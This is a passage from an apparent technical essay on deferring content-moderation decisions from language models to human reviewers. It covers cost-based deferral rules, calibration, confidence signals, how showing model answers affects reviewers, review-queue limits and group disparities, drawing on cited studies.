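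| Tev1-4B | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 9 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Laya | 12 of 12 | 6 of 11 |
| Nimble-9B | 11 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Jev | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Von | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

Sending low-confidence answers to reviewers would catch Jev's more stereotyped answers but miss those from the two Clef models, which also had the highest bias scores in the audit. One question describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, gives no other information, and asks which group uses drugs. Clef-flash answered "poor people" with a probability of 0.95.

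Low confidence and flipping are linked partly because a small disturbance can reverse the order of two options with almost equal probabilities. The comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show how many flips a given confidence threshold would catch. The models also calculate confidence differently, so the size of the gap is hard to compare between them. Even so, low confidence went with flipping almost everywhere. It is a reasonable warning that an answer depends on how the prompt presents the options, but a high-confidence answer can still be biased. The audit covered social stereotypes in English, so it didn't test whether the same holds for bias between political parties.

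### Two simple rules

Steady confidence best indicates reliability when each question has one right answer that the model has either learned or hasn't. A model that has learned the answer repeats it confidently, while one that hasn't tends to give different answers each time. In the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.86 out of a possible 1 on such questions, compared with 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the answer-order audit, accuracy on questions whose context gave the answer rose from 49% at confidences below 0.5 to 97% at 0.9 or above. Steady high confidence from a strong model is therefore real evidence that its answer is right when public records can settle a disputed claim.

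The rule fails on shared errors and when a model settles on one interpretation of an unclear question. Clef-flash's answer about drug use would also pass a test of steadiness.

The best evidence that variability indicates ambiguity comes from the political coding study by Nakamura and colleagues. Over repeated runs, GPT-OSS 20B changed its label far more often on texts that split the coders than on texts that didn't (41% against 11%). A changed label therefore multiplies the odds that a text is contested by 41/11, or about 3.7. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 15% and 12%, so a change multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

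Confidence can also vary for reasons other than ambiguity, such as several valid answers, the order of the options or the wording of the prompt. A separate estimate of ambiguity, like the one Staliūnaitė and colleagues used, might help distinguish ambiguity from these other causes. However, their method needed training questions labelled for ambiguity, which a moderation team may not have.

Steady labels are even weaker evidence that a text is clear than unsteady labels are that it is contested. Ten identical answers from GPT-OSS lower the odds that a text is contested by only about a third. Ten identical answers from Gemma 3 27B indicate almost nothing about whether people would agree, because the model almost never changed its label.

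## Deciding which cases to defer

A platform that knows why a model's confidence is steady or unsteady still has to decide which posts a person should review. The choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how much a review costs.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a post breaks the rule. Leaving up a post that breaks the rule costs $C_{fn}$ (a false negative), removing one that doesn't costs $C_{fp}$ (a false positive), and a human review costs $C_h$. The expected costs of the three options are

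$$\text{leave up: } C_{fn}\,p \qquad \text{remove: } C_{fp}(1-p) \qquad \text{review: } C_h$$

The decision risk $r(p)$ is the expected cost of the cheaper automatic action. The platform should defer the post when this risk is higher than the cost of review:

$$r(p) = \min\big(C_{fn}\,p,\ C_{fp}(1-p)\big) > C_h$$

The idea goes back to Chow, who described an optimal rule for rejecting cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* attributes to him a cost-based version, in which a classifier abstains when its expected risk exceeds the cost of abstaining.

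Suppose a missed violation costs 5, a wrongful removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5.

| Probability of a violation | Leave up | Remove | Decision risk | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 | Leave up |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Review |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Review |
| 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Review |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Remove |

Leaving a post up has a higher expected loss than a review when $5p > 0.5$, or $p > 0.1$. Removing it has a higher expected loss than a review when $1 - p > 0.5$, or $p < 0.5$. The platform should therefore defer posts between 0.1 and 0.5. The risk is highest where both automatic actions have the same expected loss, at $p = C_{fp}/(C_{fn}+C_{fp})$, here 1/6. A post at 0.15 is among the riskiest, although the model's confidence that it doesn't break the rule would be 85%.

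If the ballot post's score of 0.8 is calibrated, the system removes the post without a review, at an expected loss of 0.2. But a platform might consider wrongful removal of political speech the worse mistake. If it assigns a loss of 5 to removing an allowed post and 1 to missing a violation, the deferral range shifts to scores between 0.5 and 0.9, and the ballot post goes to a reviewer even though its score hasn't changed.

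Review can also be too expensive to use at all. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, the cost of rejecting a case has to lie between the costs of a right and a wrong prediction. With two labels the limit is lower, because the decision risk never exceeds

$$\frac{C_{fn}\,C_{fp}}{C_{fn}+C_{fp}}$$

When the two kinds of error cost 5 and 1, a review can be worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.83, so a review that costs 0.9 never is. When both errors cost the same, a review has to cost less than half as much as an error.

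The deferral rule needs accurate probabilities only near its thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system that accepts a positive label above 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A moderation team can do the same by using posts with known outcomes to set one threshold for removing a post and another for leaving it up.

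### What spread adds to the rule

Suppose a model reads the same post twice and scores it 0.05 the first time and 0.25 the second. With the first set of costs, a system that has to act automatically would leave the post up after the first reading and remove it after the second. If the system could defer, it would still leave the post up after the first reading but would send it to a reviewer after the second. It would also send the post to a reviewer if it used the mean score of 0.15.

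Single readings also make the risk look too low on average. The decision risk is 0.25 at the first reading and 0.75 at the second, with an average of 0.50, but at the mean it is 0.75. This happens because the risk curve is concave: it is the lower of two straight lines, one rising and one falling. For any set of readings $p_1, \dots, p_K$ with mean $\bar{p}$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r(p_k) \le r(\bar{p})$$

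The two sides are equal if the readings are all above or all below 1/6, so the effect arises only when the automatic action with the lower expected loss differs between readings.

If the true probability is 0.15, leaving the post up has an expected loss of 0.75, and deferring it has a loss of 0.50. A system that acts on one reading does each half the time, so its average loss is 0.625. A system that averages both readings first always defers the post, so its loss is 0.50. The extra reading reduces the loss by 0.125, which is probably far more than the reading itself adds.

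If the mean of the readings is calibrated, only the mean matters for choosing an action, because each action's expected loss is linear in $p$. Suppose repeated readings are always 0.15 for posts in one group and alternate between 0.05 and 0.25 for posts in another. If 15% of each group breaks the rule, each action has the same expected loss for both groups. Adding a penalty for spread would send more of the second group to reviewers without lowering the expected loss.

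Spread is still a reason to read a post again, because it shows how uncertain the mean is. Extra readings are most valuable near the lower threshold. Leaving up a post whose true probability is 0.15 adds 0.25 to the expected loss compared with reviewing it, while removing one at 0.45 adds only 0.05, even though both probabilities are 0.05 inside the range for deferral.

Spread among a post's readings can also be a sign of miscalibration. A post has only one probability, so if its mean reading is calibrated, its separate readings can't all be. Suppose the means in a set of contested posts average 0.15, and scores vary as much within posts as between them. If a post has a single reading of 0.05, the best estimate is about halfway between that reading and the average. That is 0.10, which puts a post that looked safe to leave up right at the threshold.

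Finally, spread means that a platform treats similar cases differently. If two users post the same sentence and only one loses the post, that user has a fair complaint even if the total cost is as low as possible. The cost rule doesn't count this unequal treatment. A platform can reduce the problem by averaging a fixed number of readings, or by storing its decision and applying it to identical posts.

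### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows how well a signal identifies cases to defer. The system decides cases in order from most to least certain, and the curve plots the error rate among the decided cases against coverage, the share of cases decided so far. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

The four posts in the first section had confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the model was wrong only about the one at 0.8. The error rate is 0 at 25% and 50% coverage, 1/3 at 75% and 1/4 at 100%. The AURC is the average of these rates, about 0.15. Deferring only the least certain post would raise the error rate of the automatic decisions from 1/4 to 1/3, because the model was right about that post. A curve can also weight mistakes by how serious they are, which is better when one kind is worse than the other.

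### Human disagreement and decision risk

A post that divides people isn't always worth reviewing under the cost rule. If half of all raters think a post breaks the content rule and $p$ is 0.5, removing it costs 0.5 under the first set of costs, the same as a review. Karan Yadav tested how far the two quantities diverge in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, a single-author preprint.

The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav included a higher proportion of contested comments than ordinary traffic contains. He treated the raters' share as the probability of a violation, which is a modelling choice, since an even split may reflect a conflict of values rather than a 50% chance of being wrong. The test covered one model, an anonymised commercial product that returns probabilities instead of text and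 costs about $0.000025 per comment.

The model answered ten yes/no questions about each comment. One asked whether it was toxic, six asked about specific kinds of toxicity such as insults and threats, and three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether it targeted a person. Yadav compared two measures of uncertainty. The first, which the preprint calls native confidence, uses only the main question. It is 1 when the answer is 0.5 and falls to 0 at either end:

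$$u_{\text{main}} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

The second averages the binary entropy $H$ of the six answers $p_j$ about kinds of toxicity, so it is high when the model is undecided about several of them:

$$u_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} H(p_j)$$

The model's scores hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009 over five repeats. But its uncertainty about the main question was no better than chance at finding the quarter of comments that divided raters most. It gave 0.96 to a sarcastic comment that only 30% of raters had called toxic, and would have given almost the same score on another run. The sub-questions were much better at finding disagreement, but they barely reduced costs. The table shows both results, using the first set of costs above.

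| How to choose comments for review | Finding disagreement (AUROC) | Area under the cost curve |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the main question | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Uncertainty over the sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Decision risk, after recalibration | not reported | 0.505 |
| Closeness to 0.5, after recalibration | not reported | 0.554 |
| Oracle | not reported | 0.417 |

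Yadav argues that the main question's advantage on cost is largely a coincidence caused by miscalibration. The model overestimated toxicity so much that comments it scored at 0.5 had a recalibrated probability of only 0.24. Deferring the comments scored closest to 0.5 therefore selected ones whose recalibrated probability was fairly close to 1/6, where decision risk is highest. After recalibration, deferring by closeness to 0.5 did slightly worse than random choice, while deferring by decision risk did as well as the original signal. A better-calibrated model or different costs could remove the coincidence. The original signal still beat the sub-questions in 12 of 15 combinations of costs, including all those in which a missed violation cost at least three times as much as a wrongful removal.

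The preprint's description of the original signal as close to the oracle is too favorable, because the signal achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice.

The sub-questions were less successful at finding disagreement in other data. On 7,599 comments from a different platform, with hate speech in place of toxicity, their AUROC fell to 0.52. Even on a subset of 435 comments within Civil Comments, it was only 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the main question. Yadav argues that sub-questions work only when they match what people disagree about. The results for the three questions on sarcasm, coded language and targets support this, since they reached only 0.52 on the original data. But Yadav didn't test new sub-questions written for hate speech, which would have checked the explanation directly.

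Other teams can't yet repeat the test on the same product, because Yadav doesn't name it. The broader point, that disagreement and decision risk are different, depends less on the product because it follows from the cost rule. How far they differ on election posts is unknown. Sub-questions for the ballot post might be whether it states that fraud took place, whether it hints at fraud, and whether it criticises officials. But a platform would have to check that these questions identify the posts its own moderators disagree about.

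### Comparing signals

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared three confidence signals on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks. Six open models decided whether to flag each item. The agreement signal came from five sampled answers per item. The table gives each signal's AURC, and the error rates when the model decides every item or only the half with the highest token probability.

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
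|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Token probability did best for every model, and agreement did worst for all but OLMo. In larger comparisons on trivia and arithmetic, by contrast, agreement tended to do best. A likely reason for the difference is that, with two labels and five samples, agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which leaves many items tied. A platform with access to token probabilities should therefore try them before paying for repeated answers.

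All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a score by a number $T$ that fits the model's past accuracy:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L/T}}, \qquad L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For Llama, the best $T$ was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. The correction reduced the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change how the items ranked by confidence.

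The order can change if the platform ranks cases by decision risk instead. Suppose two posts have violation scores of 0.01 and 0.60. With the first set of costs, their risks are 0.05 and 0.40, so the second looks more urgent. Llama's correction changes the scores to 0.38 and 0.51 and the risks to 0.62 and 0.49, so the first post should now go to a reviewer first. Calibration therefore affects which cases to defer whenever the two kinds of mistake have different costs.

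Calibration on a benchmark may not hold on a platform, either. Half of Hu's items were harmful, but violations are usually much rarer on a platform. If 5% of a platform's posts break the rule, a post that scores 0.5 on a scale calibrated to balanced data has about a 0.05 probability of breaking it, assuming that harmful and harmless posts otherwise resemble those in the benchmark. Under the cost rule, the system should leave that post up, even though its score is at the threshold for removal.

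Tests on social-science labels also favour token probabilities. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) had three models label the stance of tweets, the ideology of political books and the framing of news about gun violence. They measured how quickly a reviewer who started with the least certain labels would find the errors, on a scale where random order scores about 50. Ordering the labels by the models' stated confidence scored 55.0 on average, while ordering them by the gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely labels scored 64.2. Adding up these gaps across the models that chose the same label scored 66.8. Stated confidence was much more useful from GPT-4o, where it scored 59 to 66, than from Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 52 to 55.

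Flan UL2, an older open model, mislabeled 24% of the tweets in the stance task. Checking the 20% of its labels with the lowest combined confidence found about half of these errors. About 60% of the checked labels were wrong, as were about 15% of the unchecked ones. This was one of the combined method's best results. On the ideology task, also with Flan UL2, the combined method did worse than that model's gap alone.

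When a service doesn't show token probabilities, using stated confidence to choose cases for review can still be better than choosing them at random. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had four models classify tweets about disasters and selected the 20% with the lowest stated confidence for human checking. If people correct every error they see, this gives higher accuracy than checking a random 20% in every test except Mistral 7B's classification of tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu.

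They also gave models a whole list of tweets and asked them to choose which to check. The models often returned the wrong number of tweets, and shuffling the list changed their choices. It is safer to ask about each post separately and let ordinary software sort the answers.

### Learning when to defer

A platform can also combine several signals by training a second, simpler model to predict when the first is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their language model answered "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A linear model then used the language model's token probabilities, stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer to estimate the chance that its yes/no label was right.

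On English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the combination separated GPT-4o-mini's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal. On short videos in 12 languages, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The video test had only about 800 training examples, and the method needs labelled examples for each new task. Prompts asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident and worse calibrated, so the main results leave out such prompts.

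The reported savings are less convincing. For GPT-4o-mini on the text data, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of \$38 with the combined model, compared with \$132 for the best single signal and \$127 for never using a reviewer. But their formula adds a cost for every error the system misses and also subtracts an amount for every error a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice.

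A simpler count gives a very different result. The test set contained 135 errors, and the published scores imply that the 148 cases the combined model sent to reviewers included about 100 of them. A review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, so the 148 reviews and roughly 35 missed errors together cost as much as about 130 errors, only 4% less than reviewing no cases. The combined model was still clearly better at choosing cases than the single signal, which would have cost as much as about 234 errors.

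The cost rule explains this result. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an error, and here it cost more. About two thirds of the answers sent to reviewers were wrong, so the platform could have reversed all 148 without any reviews and been left with about 83 errors. If a review had cost a fifth as much as an error, reviewing the same answers would have cut the total cost by about half.

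The two "inconclusive" answers may be useful for more than reducing cost. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and treating inconclusive definitions as a reason to update the policy or retrain the model. Ideally, the model would answer "inconclusive definition" for the ballot post, because the policy doesn't mention insinuations. In the experiments, leaving out these answers raised the cost, but the study didn't test whether people agreed with the model about why a case was unclear.

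### What a guarantee assumes

Some methods guarantee a minimum level of agreement with people on the cases a model decides alone. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents one for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement $\alpha$, such as 10%, and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, also 10% in the paper's tests.

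The method needs a calibration set of cases with human labels. It starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the model disagrees with the human labels on cases above that threshold. It then uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the model disagrees on 12 of 200 cases, the observed rate is 6% but the limit is just under 9%. The method keeps lowering the threshold and retesting as long as the limit is at or below $\alpha$, then uses the last threshold that passed. With both settings at 10%, even a model that never disagrees needs at least 22 cases above the threshold to pass.

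Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, passing cases from cheaper models to more expensive ones when confidence was low. With a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 56% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 with a fixed threshold of 0.9 met the target in only 42% of the splits. This rose to 47.5% when the threshold was the one that just reached 90% agreement on the calibration set, with no allowance for chance.

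They calculated their confidence score by showing the model examples labelled by each of five people in turn and averaging its answers. On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. But most of the improvement may come from averaging over different prompts, because the error fell to 0.11 even when the examples had random labels.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The first is that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation, in which the texts came from different language models, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of splits. A new election rumour could be a much larger change. The second is that the majority label is the right answer, so a six-to-four vote counts as much as a unanimous one. The third is that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. If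 a model's most confident answers include many shared errors, the method may stop before it accepts any cases.

Even if all three hold, the guarantee covers only average agreement across all posts. Suppose 10% of the posts a system decides are political, and it agrees with people on 68% of those and 98% of the rest. Overall agreement is 95%, so the system would meet a 95% target despite its poor result on political posts. A platform can calibrate separately for political posts, but each group then needs enough labelled cases. The guarantee also counts a missed violation and a wrongful removal as the same mistake, so a platform that considers one worse than the other should test the two separately.

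Annotators disagreed somewhat more on the cases the system deferred. On average, 82% chose the majority label on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases it decided. This is encouraging, but annotators still mostly agreed on the deferred cases, so the method can't replace a direct measure of disagreement.

### A rule with two channels

Since no single signal finds both costly errors and contested posts, a platform can use two channels and defer a post if either one selects it:

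$$r(\bar{p}) > C_h \quad\text{or}\quad D > d$$

The first channel applies the cost rule to the calibrated mean $\bar{p}$ of several readings. The second compares a measure of disagreement $D$, such as the Gini impurity of labels from several models, with a threshold $d$ that depends partly on available reviewer time.

With the first set of costs, the ballot post's mean of 0.8 gives a decision risk of 0.2, so the system could remove the post under the first channel. But if nine of 13 models would take it down and four would leave it up, the post's Gini impurity is 0.43, and the second channel can send it to a reviewer.

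A review in the second channel may cost more than it saves on that post alone. Reviewing the ballot post costs 0.5 and avoids an expected cost of 0.2. But if the decision also settles how to treat two similar posts, it avoids a total expected cost of 0.6, which is more than the cost of the review. A platform may also want people to make contested decisions about political speech regardless of cost, which is a value judgment that can't be derived from confidence scores.

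The two channels need different evidence:

| | Costly errors | Contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Calibrated mean score and the cost of each mistake | Disagreement among models, or sub-questions |
| Human labels | A final ruling on each test post | About ten independent judgments of each test post |
| Test | Lower total cost than deferring the same number at random | Higher signal on posts that divide moderators |
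| Main weakness | Shared errors | May fail on a new topic or rule |

For the first channel, the platform should check calibration close to its thresholds. With 400 posts that score about 0.1, it can measure the share that breaks the rule to within about three percentage points. It should check political posts separately. It should also use the same number of readings as the live system, because averaging readings changes the distribution of scores.

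For the second channel, moderators should judge posts without seeing the model's answer or one another's votes. The test posts need to include some with low disagreement scores, or the platform can't tell how many contested posts the channel misses. Political swap pairs can show whether either channel defers posts about one side more often.

Neither channel finds a confident error that all the models share. To find such errors, the platform must have people review a random sample of the posts it would otherwise decide automatically. If it decides 10,000 posts a day this way and reviewers check 1% of them, it will have 3,000 checked posts after a month, enough to measure an error rate of 2% to within about half a percentage point. The weighting method Gligorić and colleagues used can then combine these posts with the deferred ones.

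The platform should repeat these tests after changing the model, the rule or the prompt. Even small changes to a prompt can affect the results. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to the two labels, the balance between false alarms and missed violations reversed in four of 12 tests.

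## What human reviewers can and cannot settle

A deferral rule sends a case to a person, but what that person can do depends on why the case was hard. A moderator who receives the ballot post may have to correct a mistake, decide a question of values, or report that the moderation rule doesn't cover the post.

### Errors, rulings and gaps in the rule

If the doubt is about whether the county found 4,000 ballots, there is a right answer, and one reviewer with access to the county's records is enough to find it, unless reviewers often make mistakes. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of five 94%.

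Suppose the facts are known and the policy does cover insinuations, but only those that do serious harm to trust in the election. Six moderators out of ten would leave the post up and four would remove it, because they weigh that harm against free speech differently. The reviewer is then using the platform's authority to decide, not correcting an error by the model, and the result depends on who gets the post. A random moderator would leave it up 60% of the time, a majority of three 65%, and a majority of five 68%, so adding people barely reduces the role of chance. A panel is still worth having for such posts if its members come from different political sides and give their reasons, and if the platform applies their ruling to similar posts.

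Moderators also split when the rule has a gap, for example if the policy mentions claims of fraud but not hints of it. A vote settles only the post under review, and next week's panel may vote the other way on a similar one. The platform should instead rewrite the rule. In the codebook experiment, this increased agreement among both coders and online workers. Reviewers therefore need an option besides "leave up" and "take down" to report that the rule doesn't settle a case.

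Asking moderators for their reasons helps to distinguish a gap in the policy from a conflict of values. If they read the same sentence of the policy differently, it needs clearer wording. When they agree on its meaning but still disagree about the case, clearer wording won't help much and someone has to decide. Because panels are expensive, it makes sense to check the facts first, then the rule, and to convene a panel only for the cases that remain unsettled.

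### What happens when reviewers see the model's answer

A review screen can show the post alone, or add the model's answer, its confidence and its reasons. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind on a task with right answers. People recruited online checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A separate model with web search did the same, with its confidence measured as the agreement among up to 50 sampled answers. The model was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority was right more often, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

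They then tested the less certain sentences in ten versions of the task, each with about 72 different people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. Search results with quoted evidence worked best. They raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5% unaided). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those working unaided, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also led people to follow the model's mistakes.

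When raters could see evidence on the screen, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Practice may explain part of that gain, because Jain and colleagues compared these raters with unaided ones from an earlier round. By the last round, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped, and raters who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence together did worse than unaided raters. A review screen that helps new moderators may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

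A language model's answer can make people more accurate, but also showing them its confidence adds little. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer yes/no reasoning questions, state how sure they were, and then revise both. Before revising, one group saw a language model's answer and another saw the answer with the model's confidence. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, with no significant difference between the two groups. But people's overconfidence, the gap between how sure they were and how often they were right, grew by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 points with the confidence as well. A deferral system sends reviewers the answers in which the model has low confidence. In this experiment, low meant between 80% and 90%, and those answers didn't improve accuracy but still made people surer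 of themselves.

A model's suggestions can strongly influence reviewers when a text has several plausible labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations with themes from a codebook. The main set contained 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York, each labelled by five people. When people did not see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When people saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of suggested labels that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The suggestions made people more confident in their work but no faster.

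Seeing the model's suggestions may have helped some annotators notice themes they would otherwise have overlooked, but it meant their agreement was no longer independent evidence that a label was right. It also made GPT-4 look more accurate. The model's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If all ten moderators see "take down, 0.8" above the ballot post, a six-to-four split could turn into apparent agreement, and the platform would conclude that the post was clear.

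Reviewers may do better if they know that the system deferred a case, as long as they don't see its answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people wildlife camera photographs that a model had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with a message that the model had deferred. On photographs that the model got wrong, showing people only its prediction lowered their accuracy to 41.9%, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Bondi and colleagues doubt that these exact effects would hold for other tasks or for experts.

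The safest design hides the model's answer and score until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Until then, the screen can show that the system deferred the post, along with the thread, the rule and any relevant records. Afterwards it can reveal the answer, which may bring up something the reviewer missed. Deciding first protects only partly against overconfidence, since the people in Sun and colleagues' experiment also answered first and still became overconfident. The platform should therefore keep the first decision, use only first decisions to measure calibration and disagreement, and ask a second reviewer if the first wants to change theirs.

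*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) makes a legal argument for showing uncertain predictions to the person who decides, under a warning flag, rather than withholding them. It considers lending and criminal sentencing under UK law, and objects that withholding discards information and puts people with uncertain predictions through a different process from everyone else. It leaves open whether flags lead to better decisions. Revealing the answer after the first decision meets part of this objection to withholding. None of the experiments used trained moderators or election posts, so a platform should test its own screen by showing the answer first to a random half of its reviewers.

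### When the queue is full

The cost rule gives every review the same weight, even though reviewing one post delays any others that are waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

Their model of a congested queue divides posts into types. Each post has a true harm $c$ for every period in which it is visible, and $c$ is negative if the post does more good than harm. A reviewer can see $c$, while the system knows only how $c$ varies within type $k$. Without a review, the system takes the action with the smaller expected loss per period:

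$$r_k = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-c,0)]\big)$$

The first term is the loss from leaving the post up and the second the loss from removing it. This is the decision risk again, with the size of the harm included. If people will view the post for $\ell_k$ periods, an immediate review can save $r_k \ell_k$. But each post in the queue delays others, and the model estimates that cost by $Q_k$, the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The system adds a post to the queue if

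$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k > Q_k$$

where $\beta$ converts avoidable loss into places in the queue.

Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and the ballot post's risk is 0.2 per hour. If people will keep reading the post for 24 more hours, the left side is 48, so the post joins the queue if fewer than 48 similar posts are waiting. If people will read it for only two more hours, the limit is 4. With 30 such posts in the queue on the morning after the election, a post with 24 hours of reading left would get a review and one with two hours left wouldn't, even though the model gave both the same score.

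Reviewing the most borderline posts isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. Suppose posts of one type do harm of 0.1 half the time and good of 0.1 the other half. Their average is zero, but a review saves only 0.05 per period. Posts of another type do harm of 3 in four cases out of five and good of 2 in the fifth. Their average clearly favours removal, yet a review saves 0.4, because it keeps up the one post in five that does good. A system that defers only posts with an average near zero would send reviewers the first type, where review helps less.

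Lykouris and Weng prove that a system that uses no reviewers, or relies on them for everything, can have an excess loss that grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view. With their rule, the loss grows only with the square root of that time. They assume that a review reveals the true harm, which is reasonable when reviewers are correcting errors. But a contested post takes up five review slots if a panel of five judges it, and another panel might have decided the opposite.

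Unsteady confidence can send reviewers posts that don't need review. With a calibrated average of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.8, as in the earlier example, raising the standard deviation between runs from 0.03 to 0.10 increases the share of posts sent to reviewers from 5% to 31%. On 10,000 posts a day, reviews rise from about 500 to 3,100. If reviewers can handle only 2,000, the backlog grows by 1,100 a day. After a week, a new post waits almost four days for review, by which time most of its readers have probably seen it.

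The posts that overload the review queue are no riskier than those that stay out of it, since only chance determines which of them score below 0.8. Posts that average 0.75 score above the threshold on 31% of runs and then miss the review they should get. Averaging five runs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.045 and the number of unnecessary reviews to about 1,300 a day. If the spread comes from the prompt's wording, the platform has to average over different wordings instead.

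Reviewer capacity can also run out much sooner in one language than in another. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system that ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and by engagement in their first ten minutes, with moderators starting at the top. About 1,000 moderators could prevent a large share of engagement with hateful tweets in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many, because of differences in tweet volume and in how well the model detected hate speech.

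### One threshold, different groups

A model that is less accurate on one group's posts will also treat that group differently when it defers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers on five image or text datasets and let them abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. Each dataset contained groups for which a misleading shortcut failed. In Civil Comments, for example, they grouped comments by toxicity and mention of Christianity.

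Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five sets but did least for the groups that started with the lowest accuracy. In a task comparing pairs of sentences, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On Civil Comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the threshold changed, and on a set of portrait photographs it fell steadily. These groups had a disproportionate number of confident errors, so a higher threshold removes more of their right answers than of their wrong ones from the automatic decisions. The classifiers are old, and current language models may rely on different shortcuts, but the result shows that a threshold can improve the average while failing a particular group.

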